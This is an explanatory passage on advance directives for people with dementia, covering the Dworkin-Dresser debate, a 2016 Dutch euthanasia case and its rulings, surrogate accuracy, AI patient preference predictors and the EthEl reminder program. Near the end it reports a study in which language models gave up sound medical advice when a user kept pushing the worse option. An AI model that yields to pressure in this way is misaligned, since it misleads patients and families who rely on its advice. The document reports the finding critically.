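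Dworkin tested the idea on the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a paper refusing blood even if he later begs for it. If the man is of sound mind when he begs, doctors should give him the blood. Dworkin thought they should withhold it if the accident that made him need it has also left him temporarily deranged, and he will be appalled to have received it once he recovers his reason. He concluded that the decision depends on whether the man is able to change his mind, not on whether he will regret the transfusion, because doctors would give blood to a sane man who was certain to regret it the next day.

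The Witness example doesn't quite settle Margo's case. Later regret cannot override a sane man's plea, but a deranged man's plea may lack the same authority, so the regret he will feel once he recovers could decide the matter. Margo will never recover and regret the antibiotics, so someone could agree with Dworkin about the Witness and still treat her.

Dworkin admitted his argument had "austere consequences". If a person with serious dementia had refused treatment in advance and now pleaded for it, respecting his autonomy would mean denying his plea. Doctors might find they could not deny it, or might have other good reasons to treat him, but treating him would violate his autonomy. Dworkin also limited precedent autonomy to people who had actually made an earlier decision about the situation they are now in. If a family infers from a man's love of physical activity that he would not want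 to live without it, their inference is only evidence of his best interests. Buchanan and Brock gave such inferences more authority.

### Dresser's defence of the present person

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, has argued since 1986 that surrogates should attend to the person as they are now. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she says that people who write directives often don't know what they are refusing. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how much illness and injury will harm their well-being. Many people adapt to new disabilities, and people usually live for years after a dementia diagnosis. A woman who refused treatment because she expected years of misery may have been wrong to expect them.

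But not everyone who refuses treatment is making that kind of prediction. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014) describes Rupina, who writes a directive like Margo's after learning a good deal about Alzheimer's disease. She knows that the disease progresses slowly and that her directive might shorten her life substantially. Someone like her might expect to be as cheerful as Margo and still not want her life to end that way. Evidence that people with dementia are often content would give her no reason to reconsider. Dresser's objection therefore works only against directives that rest on a forecast. A surrogate can't tell from a single line refusing treatment whether the directive rests on one, so people who write directives should include their reasons.

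Dresser's argument from welfare is harder to answer. A surrogate can change only the rest of Margo's life. If the surrogate lets her die of pneumonia to honor values she has forgotten, she loses her painting and everything else she enjoys. Dresser thinks that ending such patients' lives without "clear threats to their existing well-being" would conflict with accepted duties to vulnerable people.

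Dworkin's defenders can reply that people often act now for the sake of past interests, as the sailor's friend does. The judges in Claire Conroy's case made a similar point about wills. These examples show that honouring Margo's refusal would not be pointless, but they don't show that the refusal outweighs what she would lose. Carrying out a will deprives the testator of nothing, because he is dead, whereas withholding antibiotics would deprive Margo of every pleasant day she has left. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* goes further and doubts that past desires are relevant to well-being at all. Dresser (1995) doesn't need to go that far, because *Dworkin on Dementia* claims only that surrogates should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death, when people can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

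### Whether Margo is still the same person

Dresser also raised a doubt about identity. On one influential theory, a person continues to exist only while enough of her memories and character remain. If dementia destroys them, Margo is a different person from the woman who signed the directive, and that woman had no right to refuse antibiotics for someone else. Dworkin thought identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he conceded that he would have to abandon many of his arguments if it did not.

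The argument that dementia has made Margo a new person proves too much. If it were right, she would not own her house or be married to her husband, and her children would be visiting someone unrelated to them. A directive that asked for every possible treatment would lapse too. The philosopher David DeGrazia gives the more theoretical answer that human beings may essentially be conscious minds of some simpler kind, in which case they could lose the abilities that make someone a person and still survive.

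Buchanan and Brock defended following the directive even if identity is lost. They argued that if Margo is no longer a person, the earlier woman has something like a property right over her, much as people have a say over what happens to their corpses. This is hard to accept because Margo, unlike a corpse, has feelings and enjoys her afternoons.

Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, accepts that Margo may be the same individual but thinks her earlier and present selves have less reason to care about each other as the psychological ties between them weaken. He still favours the earlier self in a case like hers, partly because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live, though this doubt is hard to share given Firlik's description of Margo.

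The identity argument and the welfare argument can lead to different decisions. If Margo is a different person from the one who wrote the directive, it has no authority over her, even when she is in constant distress and treatment would only prolong it. If she is the same person, the directive is hers, and the welfare argument counts against following it only to the extent that she still has good days to lose. The welfare argument doesn't depend on a theory of identity, so Dresser could drop the identity argument without weakening her case much.

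### Jaworska on people who still value things

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepted much of what Dworkin said but argued that some people with dementia can still form critical interests. She pointed out that autonomy, as he described it, involves two separate abilities, having values and working out how to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe that it is good to help others, yet be too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks her surrogate should do that for her. If the woman once prized independence above everything but now cares about her family instead, her interest in staying alive should prevail over her earlier refusal.

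A follower of Dworkin could answer that losing a value to disease is not the same as giving it up. The woman never weighed independence against her family and decided that her family mattered more. Dworkin also described autonomy as the ability to give structure to a continuing life, which takes more than caring about something at the moment. This is a good reason to deny that she has revoked her directive, but a poor reason to ignore what she values now, because healthy people also lose values through grief or age without deciding to, and we still treat their remaining values as their own.

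It isn't clear that Jaworska's argument protects Margo, who may simply like painting. Seana Shiffrin sets a lower bar, holding that respect for autonomy should protect a person's remaining ability to control her experience by making choices. Dworkin's defenders would say that choosing a paintbrush matters far less than living by one's convictions. In her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska offers a reason to treat Margo that doesn't depend on Margo having values. She argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a life that has otherwise gone well, while Margo may die without the antibiotics. This argument is persuasive as long as Margo is content and the treatment is easy to bear, but it would be much weaker if she were frightened most of the time.

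A surrogate who withholds the antibiotics has to believe that Margo made a real decision about the condition she is in, that nothing she wants now can revoke it, and that the decision matters more than the life she would lose. A surrogate who rejects any one of these claims can consent to treatment.

### The Dutch case of 2016

Dutch courts have had to decide how far an advance directive can authorise a doctor to end someone's life. Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands, but a doctor is exempt if she meets the criteria in a law that took effect in 2002. According to *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022), the two most important are a voluntary, well-considered request and unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. A doctor may, but need not, act on a written request instead of a spoken one if the patient was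 capable when she wrote it and can no longer express her will.

*Waar op te letten bij een wilsverklaring?* (Pans, 2022), a lawyer's workshop for Dutch doctors, gives a shortened text of the directive in the case. In 2012 the woman wrote that she wanted euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was still to some extent capable of deciding. In 2015 she wrote that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was ripe. In both versions she added that she definitely did not want to go into an institution for elderly people with dementia.

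By early 2016 she was 74 and had recently moved into a nursing home. She was confused and angry, cried a lot and wandered at night. According to her medical notes for 8 March, she said that things were terrible but could not say what was terrible. Asked whether she wanted to go on living with dementia, she said several times that she did, and that she did not want to die. Two days later she did not recognise the word "dementia" and said that her memory had been poor but was now better. Asked whether she would rather be dead, she replied that she would if she became ill, but not yet.

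The nursing-home doctor later said on television that she had asked the woman three times whether she wanted to die, and that the woman had never said "yes". The doctor concluded from the answers that the woman could no longer picture her future, or even her present.

On 22 April 2016 the doctor secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee. She sat up when the doctor injected her, and it is disputed whether she was resisting or only startled. Relatives held her down while the doctor gave the fatal injection, according to Associated Press (2019).

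Four bodies then examined the doctor's conduct. Pans compares their answers to two questions:

| | Was there a valid request? | What about the woman's later words and behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Regional review committee | No. The directive had several possible readings, and the doctor should have chosen the narrowest. | She did not have to confirm the request aloud, but clear signs that she did not want to die would rule out euthanasia. |
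| Central disciplinary court | No. The doctor's reading probably matched her wishes, but the directives were too unclear. | The doctor should have tried to talk to her about it. People without capacity may still refuse. |
| District court in The Hague | Yes. She had handed over control, or the directive would be meaningless. | The doctor did not have to ask her, and her contradictory statements were no obstacle. |
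| Supreme Court | Yes. A doctor may look beyond the wording to what the writer intended. | The doctor need not ask if meaningful conversation is impossible, but signs against euthanasia can still prevent it. |

The prosecution was the first of its kind under the 2002 law (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019, *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*). The Public Prosecution Service (2019) wanted a guilty verdict but no punishment. On 11 September 2019 the district court found it proven that the doctor had ended the woman's life, but ruled that this was not punishable because the doctor had met the legal criteria. People usually call this an acquittal, although strictly it was a discharge.

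Reformatorisch Dagblad's *Uitspraak euthanasiezaak vraagt om hoger beroep* (2019) quotes the judges' view that letting someone revoke a valid request after losing capacity would go against the law's purpose. This is very close to precedent autonomy. But Dworkin required an actual decision covering the person's present situation, and it is doubtful that the woman had made one. Under the 2012 version of her request she would still have been partly capable, and under the 2015 version she would have chosen the moment herself. The court inferred that she had given that choice to others, which looks more like substituted judgment.

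Her reply on 10 March, that it was not yet time, even fits the 2015 directive, in which she had kept the decision about timing for herself. She did not know how ill she was, so the court could fairly doubt that she was refusing euthanasia in her real condition. But her confusion is not evidence that she had ever left the timing to a doctor.

The woman's welfare gives the doctor a stronger defence than her directive does. Unlike Margo, she was not contented, and Pans's summary describes her suffering as exceptionally serious. If she was afraid and distressed most of the time, Dresser's concern for her present well-being might even have favoured ending her life, although her repeated statements that she wanted to live count against this. Jaworska's argument would protect her if those statements expressed something she still valued, but the notes Pans quotes don't show whether they did.

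### The 2020 judgment and what followed

The Procurator General took the case to the Supreme Court to clarify the law. In its judgments of 21 April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a written request must specifically ask for euthanasia in a state of advanced dementia in which the writer can no longer express her will. Doctors may use other evidence to interpret the request, but they may not act on it if the person's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she described. Her suffering must be unbearable, but dementia alone can cause such suffering. The judges saw reason for the doctor to consult two independent doctors beforehand instead of one. They found no error in the district court's decision.

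Margo could not have received euthanasia under Dutch law, however clear her directive, because the law requires present suffering as well as an earlier request, and she was not suffering. The law therefore only partly follows Dworkin.

The judges also accepted that a person's irrational or unpredictable behaviour could be a reason to medicate her before euthanasia. But the same judgment allows her behaviour to rule out euthanasia, and a sedative that spares her some fear also makes it hard for her to show a refusal. A doctor should therefore look for signs of refusal over several days before sedating anyone, and treat sudden resistance as a reason to stop and reassess.

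The Dutch euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) changed their guidance in November 2020, according to NRC's *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020). If a person can no longer express her will, the committees' *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018 naar aanleiding van de arresten van de Hoge Raad* now lets a doctor treat her written directive as the request that the law requires. The Dutch medical association strongly recommends a second independent doctor who is an expert in the person's condition, according to *Euthanasia in Dementia* (2022).

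Few doctors use this freedom. *No (true) right to die* reports that in 2022 six people with advanced dementia received euthanasia on the basis of a directive, compared with 282 people with dementia who could still ask for it themselves. These figures suggest that Bert Keizer, a doctor and philosopher whom Pans quotes, was nearly right when he said in 2018 that people who can ask don't need a directive, and people who can't ask won't get euthanasia.

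Experts still disagree about the question that divides Dworkin and Dresser. In *A qualitative focus group study on legal experts’ views regarding euthanasia requests* (2024), Dutch lawyers differed on whether a person's present expressions should override her directive. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (2025), de Boer, Coers and colleagues put eleven statements to thirty medical, ethical and legal experts, who reached consensus on seven. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) examined fourteen real requests, of which doctors carried out seven. In all of them, doctors and relatives had to weigh the directive against what the person seemed to want now and how much she seemed to suffer.

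### Food and worship

Most conflicts between earlier and present wishes are about smaller things. Suppose a woman who has been vegetarian for fifty years sees her neighbour's sausages at lunch in their care home and asks for some. If she has capacity for this choice, it is hers. If she has forgotten that sausages are meat, her carer should tell her. If she then pushes the plate away, she still has the value and had only forgotten a fact, so the carer has helped her in the way Jaworska recommends.

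If she understands and wants the sausages anyway, the carer should usually let her have them. Refusing could upset her every day, and if she seems uneasy afterwards, the carer can go back to vegetarian meals. She probably never wrote a directive about her meals, so by Dworkin's rule she has no precedent autonomy to protect, and her fifty years as a vegetarian are only evidence about her best interests. A directive to withhold food altogether raises the same problem as Margo's, because following it would kill the person who wrote it. Shelton argues that directives should apply less to feeding than people often presume.

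How much one meal of meat matters depends on why she avoided meat. If she did it for her health, one meal hardly matters. If she kept a religious dietary law all her life, she may have cared about never breaking it, and even one lapse can't be undone. Her carers should keep forbidden food away from her table and offer her something similar that her religion allows. If she takes a neighbour's bacon anyway, pulling it out of her hands would frighten her and protect very little.

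The same approach works for worship. A lifelong atheist may come to love the hymns at her care home's Sunday service. Her daughter can take her every week without betraying her, since people can enjoy a hymn without believing it. She can stop if her mother becomes distressed. Having her mother baptised would be different, because it would be a public statement about what her mother believed. If a devout Catholic refuses to get up for Mass, her son should first try a later service or ask the priest to visit. If she also sends the priest away, her son should let her sleep and ask her again the next week.

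## Predicting what the person would have chosen

Substituted judgment requires a surrogate to predict what the person would have chosen. This can be hard even for close relatives. A son may know that his mother went to Mass every week but not whether she would want a ventilator. In studies, surrogates get about a third of such predictions wrong. Bioethicists have therefore proposed software that would predict the person's choice from surveys of similar people, or from the person's own emails and messages. In early tests, such software has done about as well as relatives, or slightly better.

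### How well relatives do

The figure of one third comes from a 2006 review of 16 studies by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. Their 2007 paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explains how the studies worked. Researchers described situations in which people could no longer decide for themselves, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked them whether they would then want a ventilator, resuscitation or some other treatment. Each person's surrogate separately predicted the answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of people and their surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

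Surrogates the person had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have picked, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the person were no more accurate than those who had not. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

In later research on couples, cited in *I Wish I Knew*, people who had done some advance care planning likewise did not predict their partner's wishes more accurately. Talking about the end of life seems only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which is worrying if they become surer but no more accurate.

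Results are similar for people with dementia and other cognitive impairment. In the studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement between surrogates and the people they represented was 71 per cent, but individual results ranged from 33 to 100 per cent. Two of the older studies give more reason to think that conversation helps. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed the person's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better if they had listened to the person discuss her values with a researcher. Both studies were small, but perhaps conversation helps when somebody asks the right questions, and most family conversations are too vague.

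Relatives seem to accept the standard even when they err. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of their mistakes may have come from being more or less willing to take risks than their partner. The family guardians in Whitton and Frolik's survey also said their own preferences influenced them.

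The person's own answers can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most people's preferences about end-of-life care stay stable over time and through changes in health, but about 30 per cent of people change theirs unpredictably. People also adapt, as Dresser pointed out. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025) mentions people with severe spinal injuries who, a year later, report a better quality of life than before. So a surrogate whose prediction differs from what someone said on the day of the study may still match what she would have said a year later, and one who matches her answer that day may not match the later one. No predictor could be 100 per cent accurate for people whose preferences change unpredictably.

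### From similar people to the person's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether doctors could predict a person's choice as well as surrogates do, knowing only her prognosis. Polls suggested that most Americans would want life-saving treatment if it might leave them able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The researchers therefore used a rule that someone wants treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of that much recovery. In the scenarios with enough data, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time, about as often as surrogates, who were right 78.4 per cent of the time. Surrogates are usually right 68 per cent of the time, and probably did better here because these scenarios were easier.

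*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how, in 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor. Researchers would first ask many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about what they would want in various medical situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When someone lost capacity, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the model might estimate, for example, a 90 per cent chance that she would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in severe dementia.

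Critics objected that this describes people like her rather than her in particular. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely next words. Developers would fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on her emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and interviews. A surrogate or doctor would then describe her condition and the options, and the model would predict her choice.

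The model could also give reasons for its prediction. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the proposers' reply to their critics, describes a hypothetical model that cites a 1990 email. In the email, a man called John told a friend, whose father could not communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

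The proposers had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype by April 2026. Several of them work at the National University of Singapore, where a team is developing a version that learns someone's priorities by taking them through scenarios, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. Belanger (2025) reported in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* that no hospital had yet deployed an "AI surrogate" as of October 2025.

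Earp and his co-authors would usually give the prediction to a human surrogate and the doctors, who would consider it along with everything else they knew. Shalowitz and colleagues also raised the more radical possibility of replacing the surrogate with a predictor whenever nobody knew what the person wanted.

### An accurate predictor that misses every dissenter

Suppose 100 people of similar age and background have the same illness, and 85 of them would choose comfort care over further treatment. A method that always predicts comfort care would be 85 per cent accurate, well above the 68 per cent accuracy of surrogates. But it would be wrong about all 15 people who want treatment.

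A second predictor uses signs that someone differs from the majority. It correctly identifies 10 of the 15 people who want treatment, but it also wrongly predicts that 15 of the other 85 want it.

| | Right about the 85 who want comfort care | Right about the 15 who want treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "comfort care" | 85 | 0 | 85% |
| Looks for dissenters | 70 | 10 | 80% |

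The second predictor is less accurate but may still be the better choice. If doctors follow the first, 15 people who wanted treatment may die without it. If they follow the second, five may, and 15 others receive treatment that they would have refused. Unwanted treatment is also a serious wrong, but doctors can often stop it once better evidence turns up, whereas they can't reverse a death. The judges in Claire Conroy's case preferred to err on the side of preserving life for this sort of reason. A family that dreads a long death on machines might weigh the errors differently, but they can't do so with only a single accuracy figure.

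A real study found something close to the first predictor's result. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time, because almost everybody wanted the drug. Only five of the 200 people would have refused it, and surrogates predicted one of those refusals. Guessing "yes" for all 200 would have been slightly more accurate.

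Across all four scenarios in the study, surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also calculated kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, given how common each answer is. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates in general predict no more reliably than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 68 per cent, but it is nearly true of these 200.

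Shalowitz and colleagues admitted that their own rule has the same fault. In one survey of 1,311 American adults, 75 per cent said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts refusal for every respondent, including those who would want to be kept alive.

### Tests of the software

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models built to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stopped, using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland from a European survey of ageing. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of information that hospitals keep, and the third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the people's own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. Starke and Jox, who helped build the models, had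 earlier criticised the personalised predictor.

The value of 70.6 per cent accuracy depends on how many people wanted CPR. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, found that 65.2 per cent of older adults in a Swiss national survey wanted it. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, always guessing "yes" would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, and the best model would have beaten that by only about five percentage points.

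Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3 per cent of the people they surveyed knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside hospital is to survive to discharge. Those who did know were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. Many of the people who say "yes" may therefore be choosing a better chance of survival than CPR offers. Better software would not solve this problem, because a model trained on their answers will predict the same mistaken choice. If a surrogate asks what his mother would want if she knew the real odds, the answer may differ from the one she would have given in the survey.

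Language models have reached similar scores. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, predicted patients' choices between treatments with 70.5 per cent accuracy. The patients appear to be the 50 synthetic ones described in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which were based on real people's choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions comparing two treatments that differed in survival, health side effects and cost. In one experiment, GPT-4 was right 53 per cent of the time after seeing five of a patient's answers, barely better than chance, and 64 per cent after seeing ten, with little improvement beyond that.

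These patients' choices were easier to predict because their preferences were alike. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that it is still unclear whether language models can predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ. The 15 people in the example above are such individuals, and they are the main reason for wanting a personalised predictor.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such a tool in advance care planning, but it is small. The researchers built a prototype called ACPAgent on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and tried it with 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68. Six of them could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Participants told the prototype which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and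 expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with their relatives arguing over what to do. In each scenario, they decided whether they wanted CPR, read the prototype's recommendation and reasons, and then said whether they agreed. Their comments went into the prompt for the next scenario.

People agreed with the prototype's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. But in nine of those 65, the person had just chosen the opposite and changed their mind after reading the prototype's reasons. The prototype matched people's original choices in only 56 cases, or 75 per cent. Picking the more popular answer in each scenario for everyone would have matched 53. With only 15 people, a difference of three could easily be chance.

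### What accuracy leaves out

Starke and Jox object that a model might predict the right choice without capturing the person's reasons for it. They argue that to respect someone's autonomy, a surrogate has to understand and apply that person's reasoning. Earp and colleagues reply that if a patient would refuse treatment in a coma with poor odds of recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why.

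That is fair as long as the situation is the one he had in mind. One woman in Singapore chose CPR in four of the five scenarios although she knew that it seldom works. Her husband had died, and she wanted her children to feel that somebody had tried. If her children later told the doctors that they would find CPR unbearable to watch, her reason would count against it. A predictor given only her choice of CPR would still recommend it. A model can produce reasons as well as predictions, but a surrogate should check them, because a fluent reason may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. An email that the surrogate can read for himself is better evidence of her values than the model's summary.

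A more basic problem with the statistical predictor is that it estimates what a group would choose, not what this person would choose. In Mr James's case, Lady Hale rejected the standard of a reasonable patient for much the same reason. Group figures may also reflect past injustice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white Americans to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly for cultural reasons and partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor that uses race may therefore recommend resuscitating a Black woman who would refuse it. If race is left out, the predictions for people who see the matter differently may be based mainly on the white majority's preferences.

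A personalised model is meant to avoid this, but Starke and Jox worry that it could default to the most common views in its original training text. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, since developers can choose how strongly the person's own data change the model. Nobody will know how well that works until someone tests it on people with unusual wishes. The test would also need repeating when the model is updated. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 leading models 50 clinical cases and concluded that a model's values are specific to its version. An update could therefore change the prediction of what a person would have wanted, even if they had written nothing for years.

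*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if someone left relevant evidence of her wishes, a surrogate can use it without the model, and if she didn't, the model has nothing personal to work from. The second claim is persuasive, but the first assumes that the surrogate can find the evidence, and a grieving son won't read 30,000 emails in a weekend. But a search tool that found John's message from 1990 and showed it to his family would solve that problem without predicting anything.

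Old data cause a different difficulty, because a woman's emails from her fifties may be poor evidence of what she wanted at 75. Earp and colleagues answer that a model could include material from her last few weeks or months, when her relatives may not have seen her, whereas an advance directive may be many years old. But if she has dementia, her newest messages are the most likely to have been written when she was already losing capacity, or by a carer typing for her. Developers would have to choose a cut-off date, and in doing so they would take a side on whether earlier wishes should prevail over present ones. Few of the families using the software would know that anyone had made that choice.

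Social media posts are doubtful evidence too, because people write them for an audience. The proposers accept this but add that people also try to look good when they discuss their values with a doctor. They would let the person rule out any source she did not want the model to use.

### When the prediction talks

Earp and colleagues liken the personalised predictor to a "digital psychological twin". A daughter could type a question to it and get an answer in her mother's turns of phrase. She would find it very hard to treat that answer as a guess with a 70 per cent chance of being right. The nine reversals in Singapore are a warning, because those people had the best possible evidence of their own wishes and still changed their minds after reading a few paragraphs of text. Sim and colleagues think the reasons helped people to see what they really wanted. That may be right in some of the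 nine cases, but the study could not distinguish reflection from persuasion. One man complained that the prototype was "very agreeable" and never challenged him.

The user can also influence the model. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested what language models advise when the user keeps favouring the worse option. By the fifth turn, the models had changed their advice in about 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 15 per cent when the user stayed neutral. The results were almost the same whether the user was the patient or a caregiver. The study did not test simulations of relatives, but a son who badly wants his mother to live might get a simulation of her to agree with him by asking often enough, and then believe that he had her permission.

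Developers could reduce both risks by dropping the imitation. A page that gives a probability and quotes the three most relevant things she wrote, with dates, is harder to mistake for her, and its answer doesn't change when he rereads it.

The strongest reply to all these objections is that surrogates need help. Kusterbeck, who interviewed several of the proposers, writes that surrogates feel responsible for the death if they stop treatment and guilty about the suffering if they continue. Earp and colleagues think that a prediction based on the person's own data might comfort surrogates, because the decision would no longer rest on them alone. One woman in Singapore suggested that an independent recommendation could spare another participant's children from bearing the decision alone.

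This is plausible, but nobody has shown it. Shalowitz and colleagues noted that it was unclear from the few studies of surrogates whether making these decisions does them more good or harm overall. A prediction could also add to the burden. If software predicts that a woman would have refused the ventilator and her daughter can't bring herself to agree, the daughter may feel guilty about going against the prediction.

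Some surrogates are distressed even though they know what the person wanted. A man in the Singapore study knew that his mother wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A predictor would have given him no new information, though a written reminder by the bed might have helped.

### Accuracy and authority

Even if a wife can predict her husband's order in a restaurant almost every time, the waiter should still ask him. If he can't answer, her accuracy becomes useful, but it doesn't give her the authority to decide for him. That authority has to come from a power of attorney, a court, or a law that lists relatives in order, and none of these assigns it according to who predicts best. A woman may appoint her daughter while knowing that an old friend understands her better, because her daughter will have to live with the decision.

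Accuracy still matters to the argument for surrogates because one of the main reasons for letting relatives decide is that they are supposed to know what the person would want. An accuracy of 68 per cent weakens that reason. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether people care more about which decision is made or about who makes it. Because answers will differ, they suggest that an advance directive could let each person choose between a surrogate and the predictor. A person who chooses the predictor gives it authority by consenting to its use. If she never had that choice, its high accuracy in tests on other people is a poor substitute for her consent.

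A prediction can be evidence even if it has no authority of its own. Guardians in Washington and surrogates in England must both consider what the person used to want. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that predictors could improve best-interests decisions too. But New Jersey's subjective test is about the particular patient, so an old email the software found in which she refused a feeding tube could count towards it, while a finding that 90 per cent of similar women would refuse one could not.

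Some critics fear that this distinction will not hold in practice. Once a predictor has a record of being more accurate than relatives, a surrogate who disagrees with it will have to explain himself to the doctors, and perhaps to a relative's lawyer, so he will seldom use the authority he formally has. Hospitals could make disagreement easier by asking him to write down what he thinks the patient would want, and why, before anyone shows him the prediction.

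A predictor may be most useful before the person loses capacity. Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested that the software could draft her advance directive for her to correct and approve. Its mistakes would matter much less because she knows the right answers and could fix them. She should answer the questions herself before she reads the draft, or she may shift towards the software's answers, as people did in Singapore. Her surrogate would then need a prediction only for situations the directive doesn't cover.

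## A robot that reminds a patient to take medicine

Software that reminds someone to take her tablets has to act by itself, because she may refuse when nobody else is in the room, whereas software that predicts a person's choice usually leaves the decision to a human surrogate. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built an early reminder program called EthEl, which they describe in *ETHEL* (2008). When an older person refuses a dose, EthEl can accept the refusal, remind her again or notify an overseer, usually a doctor. It chooses by a rule that another program learned from four medical cases.

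### Four cases and a rule

That program, MedEthEx, advised healthcare workers on whether to accept a competent adult's rejection of a treatment or try again to change the person's mind. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) judged these two actions by three duties from medical ethics: avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that a stronger duty can override it. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who developed the idea, left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, but the Andersons and Armen wanted a method for settling them.

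They scored each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. The possible actions did not include forcing treatment on anyone. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

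The program learned from these cases:

| What the person refused, and why | Harm if accepted | Benefit lost | Fully autonomous? | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
| A drug to ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour that it was unsafe | None | Small | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he had convinced himself he had no cancer | Some | Small | No | Try again |
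| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, because he was resigned to being an outcast and probably depressed | None | Large | No | Try again |

For each case, the program subtracts one action's score on each duty from the other's. Accepting the patient's refusal of the antibiotic scores −2 on harm, −2 on benefit and +2 on autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4 on harm, −4 on benefit and +3 on autonomy.

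The learning technique, inductive logic programming, begins with a rule so general that it prefers every action to every other. It then adds conditions until the rule gives all the right answers in the training cases and none of the wrong ones. Under the finished rule, an action is preferable if its leads satisfy every condition in at least one row:

| Lead on avoiding harm | Lead on benefit | Lead on autonomy |
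|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | At least 3 |
| At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

Anderson and colleagues also state in words the rule that a healthcare worker should challenge a decision that "isn't fully autonomous" when there is "either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence".

The scoring combines three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, so only 18 cases are possible. The rule is to accept all nine fully autonomous refusals, however dangerous, and to challenge seven of the other nine. Its answers to the 14 cases outside the training set also matched the ethicists' judgement. This is a weak test because the judgements came from Buchanan and Brock's book and the project's own ethicist, and a person could have filled in all 18 answers by hand.

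### A missed painkiller and a missed heart drug

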